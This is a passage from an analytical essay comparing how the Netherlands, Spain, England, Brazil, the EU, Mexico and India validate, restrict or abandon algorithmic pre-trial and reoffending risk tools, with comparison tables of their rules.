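In 2019 Fazel and colleagues tested the tool on Dutch data covering 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. The AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68 for the prisoners, and between 0.65 and 0.68 for the other outcomes and the probation group. These figures are similar to those for American tools. The Swedish percentages did not fit Dutch offenders, so the researchers recalibrated the model. This is the right way to import a score, and many American counties have done it less well.

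In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the probation service's version of a risk assessment tool had contained serious errors for years. Among other errors, the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison had been swapped. The Inspectorate estimated that the tool misjudged the risk in about a fifth of cases, and the probation service stopped using it.

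The published study could not have revealed the swap, because it tested the researchers' formula and not the software on probation officers' computers. An AUC calculated later might not have revealed it either, since it would barely change if the two formulas differ mainly in their starting level. Calculating the results for twenty real cases by hand from the published formula and comparing them with the software's results would have revealed the swap with much less work. The PSA's software needs the same check, since staff might not score it by hand.

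### VioGén and protective orders

Spain's VioGén predicts the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The Interior Ministry has run it since 2007. A police officer fills in a questionnaire on matters such as threats, weapons, jealousy and earlier assaults, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. The police send the result to the judge who decides on a protective order. That judge can also ban the accused from contacting her or order pre-trial detention.

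In a 2016 validation by Juan José López-Ossorio and colleagues, the AUC was 0.71. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police accepted the software's level about 95% of the time, which is much closer to automatic acceptance than anything researchers found among American bail judges. Officers take on extra protection work if they override a low rating, but can blame the software if they accept it and something goes wrong.

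The same newspaper reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but it does not show that the ratings were meaningless, because most women had low ratings. If 85% did, the 15% with higher ratings accounted for 44% of the killings, and were killed at more than four times the rate of the others despite getting more protection.

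This hardly matters for the 55 women, because a low rating reduced the protection they got, and anyone who read "negligible" would not expect a killing. When Spain replaced the system in January 2025, it removed the lowest level, so every woman who reports now has at least a "low" rating. Officers no longer see a rating of no appreciable risk, but the change does not make the predictions more accurate.

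A wrongly high bail score may send an accused person to jail, whereas a wrongly low VioGén score leaves a victim without protection. A wrongly high VioGén score may lead to restrictions on the accused based on the victim's answers. The accused therefore needs to see those answers, although showing him everything could reveal the victim's plans or address.

### A police force that ran out of money

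In England, Durham Constabulary worked with the University of Cambridge on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which custody officers began to use in 2017. It rated arrested people's risk of committing a new offence within two years as low, moderate or high. People rated moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, so the tool influenced whether there would be a court hearing.

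HART was a random forest, a method that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Researchers trained it on about 104,000 custody records, and in a test on later cases it put about 63% of people in the right risk group. Its designers weighted the model to avoid labelling a dangerous person as low risk, so it often rated people as riskier than they were. American counties make the same kind of choice, but in their decision frameworks rather than inside the model.

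Durham's police force stopped using HART in 2020, saying it lacked the resources to keep refining the model and to meet the ethical and legal requirements for overseeing it. A complicated model trained on local data needs regular retraining, whereas a small county can cheaply keep using a points sheet like the PSA, even with outdated weights.

### Brazil's ban for courts

Brazil's courts use a great deal of AI but restrict its use for predicting crime. In 2020 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, issued guidelines that discouraged predictive models in criminal matters. According to Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026), the *Loomis* case influenced these guidelines. The current rules, in Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), are stricter and bar courts from developing or using systems that assess people's traits, characteristics or behaviour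 to predict crimes, or the likelihood of reoffending, in the reasoning of judicial decisions.

The ban applies only to the courts, so police and prosecutors could still use such a tool, as Colombia's prosecutors did. It covers predictions of crime, so it does not clearly cover a score that predicts only missed court dates, although another clause bars ranking people by behaviour or social situation to assess the merits of their case. Brazilian judges may still order detention because they expect the accused to reoffend, but they have to make that prediction without software, and nobody measures how often they are right.

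An annex sorts permitted uses into high and low risk. Assessing evidence and classifying facts as crimes are high risk, and systems that do either need regular audits and continuous monitoring. Summarising documents and producing supporting text for a ruling are low risk if a person supervises them. This division seems wrong for an intermediate hearing. In the pharmacy example, leaving the bus driver out of the summary affected the ruling as much as an assessment of the evidence would have. A safer rule would treat summaries of evidence as high risk and summaries of purely procedural documents as low risk.

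Enforcement is another weak point. The resolution provides for non-disciplinary monitoring by a national committee, and the Blavatnik School lists compliance as a continuing challenge. In 2025, investigators opened a case against a judge whose output had jumped from about 80 decisions a month to 969, and found rulings that lacked reasoning and cited precedents that did not exist. Monthly decision counts are a crude warning sign, but in this case they helped expose problems that a disclosure rule would probably have missed.

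In April 2026, Brazil's top court for non-constitutional matters also considered a criminal complaint in which São Paulo prosecutors relied on a report made with Gemini and Perplexity. The defence objected that nobody could reproduce or validate the method. The court treated the problem as one of the report's reliability, not of whether prosecutors had obtained it lawfully. An intermediate hearing is the natural place to question the reliability of any AI-made analysis in the prosecution's file.

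### What the EU AI Act bans

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act does not ban all crime prediction, though it is often described that way. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

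If a European court used a tool like the PSA, the failure-to-appear score would fall outside the ban, because Article 5 does not cover missing court. The new-arrest score would be closer to the ban, since age and past convictions are a kind of profile. But the Act classifies tools that estimate reoffending without relying on profiling alone as high-risk, and authorities may use these under conditions. A score that a judge weighed together with the facts of the case would probably belong in that category. It is also unclear whether a points sheet counts as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce an output. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods and software that only applies rules written by people, while Virginia's definition does not have these exclusions.

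The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) sets out the high-risk uses of AI that concern criminal courts. They include estimating the risk that someone will become a victim (as VioGén does), judging the reliability of evidence, and helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law. The last covers most of the assistants that summarise files for judges.

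Developers of high-risk systems will have to test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Authorities that use the systems will have to inform the people affected, who will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A defendant at a hearing in December 2026 can therefore rely on the ban, but not yet on the duties that would help to contest a permitted tool. The older EU directive on police data already forbids detention decisions made by a machine alone, unless national law authorises them with safeguards.

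### Spain's instruction to judges

Spain's judicial council acted before those dates. Since January 30, 2026, its instruction has forbidden judges to use AI to profile people, predict behaviour or assess risk unless the law expressly allows it. This goes further than the EU ban because it covers predictions of flight as well as crime, and applies even when a profile is only one part of the assessment.

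It does not keep VioGén out of the courtroom, though, because the police run the software, and a judge who reads the result in their file has not used the system in the ordinary sense. Another clause forbids judges to use AI results that affect their independence, directly or indirectly, but it would be strange to read this as an order to ignore a warning that a woman is in extreme danger. The council could settle the matter by saying what judges should do with scores that other authorities produce.

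For language models, the rules depend on who supplied the tool. *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026*, a summary by Delgado Martín, a judge of Spain's national criminal court, explains that judges may use outside tools only for preparation or study and only with publicly available information, never with case data. The table compares Spain with Brazil and with the Indian state of Kerala, whose High Court issued a policy for its lower courts in July 2025.

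| | Brazil | Spain | Kerala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of rulings | Allowed as a low-risk use | Allowed with official tools, if the judge reviews the whole draft | No AI for findings, orders or judgments |
| Outside chatbots | Allowed for trained users if the court offers no tool of its own | Only with public information | Only approved tools |
| Confidential case data in outside tools | Only if anonymised or technically protected | Never | Only in approved tools |
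| Record of use | Automatic, inside the court's system | Tools must make their operations traceable | Courts must record every use |

These records are of little use to a defendant who does not know they exist. In Brazil, a judge may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, and the log exists for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Spain's instruction contains no duty to tell the parties. Colombia's judicial guidelines of December 2024 are stricter and require judges to disclose and document their use of AI, although the judge in Cali whose draft conviction appeared in the file early had disclosed nothing.

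### India and the objection to probability

Indian courts have no national risk score, and the debate there is about whether they should ever have one. *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, by Jha, reports that former Chief Justice DY Chandrachud said on November 28, 2026 that AI must not decide bail or other matters of liberty on the basis of probability scores. This was one of five tests he said a tool must pass to deserve a place in the courtroom. The others were human control of decisions, telling litigants whenever AI is used in their case, reaching people without digital access, and protecting court data.

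Chandrachud has retired, so his view is not binding. It is also stricter than the law in most places, because it would exclude accurate, public and well-tested scores as well as secret ones. The main attraction of such a rule is that it is simple to apply, since nobody has to argue about AUCs at a hearing and no court has to decide how much risk is enough.

The drawbacks of banning risk scores depend on how judges behave without them. About three quarters of India's prisoners are awaiting trial. In Utah, where judges also tended to be strict, having the score led them to release more people, with no clear change in new arrests. Something similar might happen in India, but a ban would prevent anyone from testing this. However, a score built on Indian police records would reproduce any flaws in them, and a defendant without a capable lawyer could not contest it. I expect reminders, quicker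 hearings and more lawyers to help Indian defendants sooner than a score would.

### Law, data and money

Some of these differences come from deliberate legal choices, most clearly in Brazil. According to the Blavatnik School, Brazilian courts have a central database of more than 386 million lawsuits and had 178 AI projects by 2024, and federal judges described keeping AI out of criminal adjudication as a decision. With those resources, Brazil could have built a risk score. Texas also has the criminal records needed for one, but it forbids including a score in its statewide report.

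In Mexico, the law makes risk prediction irrelevant to pre-trial detention in many cases. A supervisory authority can evaluate the risk that a defendant will flee or endanger others, and share its findings with both sides. But for offences listed in Article 19 of the constitution, the judge must order pre-trial detention whatever the evaluation found. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights told Mexico to change this in 2023, but Mexico lengthened the list at the end of 2024.

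Jurisdictions also differ because of the data they have. A pre-trial score needs linked police and court records of who was released, who missed court and who was arrested again. The Netherlands had enough data to test and recalibrate a Swedish formula. Pennington County, South Dakota, could record only one outcome per case, and two New Mexico districts had no race or ethnicity data for most of their cases. Colombia had data on six million people but abandoned the tool that used it, so a large database does not show that the records are fair to learn from.

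Funding matters most after a tool is in place. Durham could not afford to maintain its model. The Dutch probation service had a published validation of its tool, but apparently nobody regularly checked the software against the formula. In the United States, a legislature can easily require a score, but counties then have to pay for staff, local validation and the supervision that the framework recommends. Where a county can't afford these, judges are likely to see a score based on data from elsewhere and a recommendation for services the county doesn't have.

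The table sets the main examples side by side. "Unclear" means that no published rule settles whether the defence sees the result.

| Jurisdiction | Tool or use | Stage | What the defence can see | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | PSA and state framework | First hearing | Scores and recommendation | Judge | In use |
| Oklahoma | Validated risk score | Release decision | Results, on request | Judge | Required from January 2027 |
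| Illinois | Optional risk score | Release decision | Scoring system and inputs | Judge, never on the score alone | In force |
| Colombia | PRiSMA | Prosecutor's detention request | Unclear | Prosecutor, then judge | Suspended |
| Netherlands | OxRec | Probation advice to the court | Probation report | Judge | Stopped in 2026 |
| Durham, England | HART | Prosecution or diversion | Unclear | Custody officer | Stopped in 2020 |
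| Spain | VioGén | Protective order | Risk report in the police file | Judge | In use, revised in 2025 |
| Spain | Risk assessment by judges using AI | Any | Not applicable | Judge | Barred unless a law allows it |
| Brazil | Predicting reoffending in rulings | Any | Not applicable | Judge | Barred for courts |
| European Union | Crime prediction from profiling alone | Any | Not applicable | Not applicable | Banned since February 2025 |
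| European Union | Other reoffending tools, assistants for judges | Any | Notice and explanation, once the duties start | Human with power to overrule | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Kerala, India | AI for findings or orders | Any | Not applicable | Judge | Barred since July 2025 |
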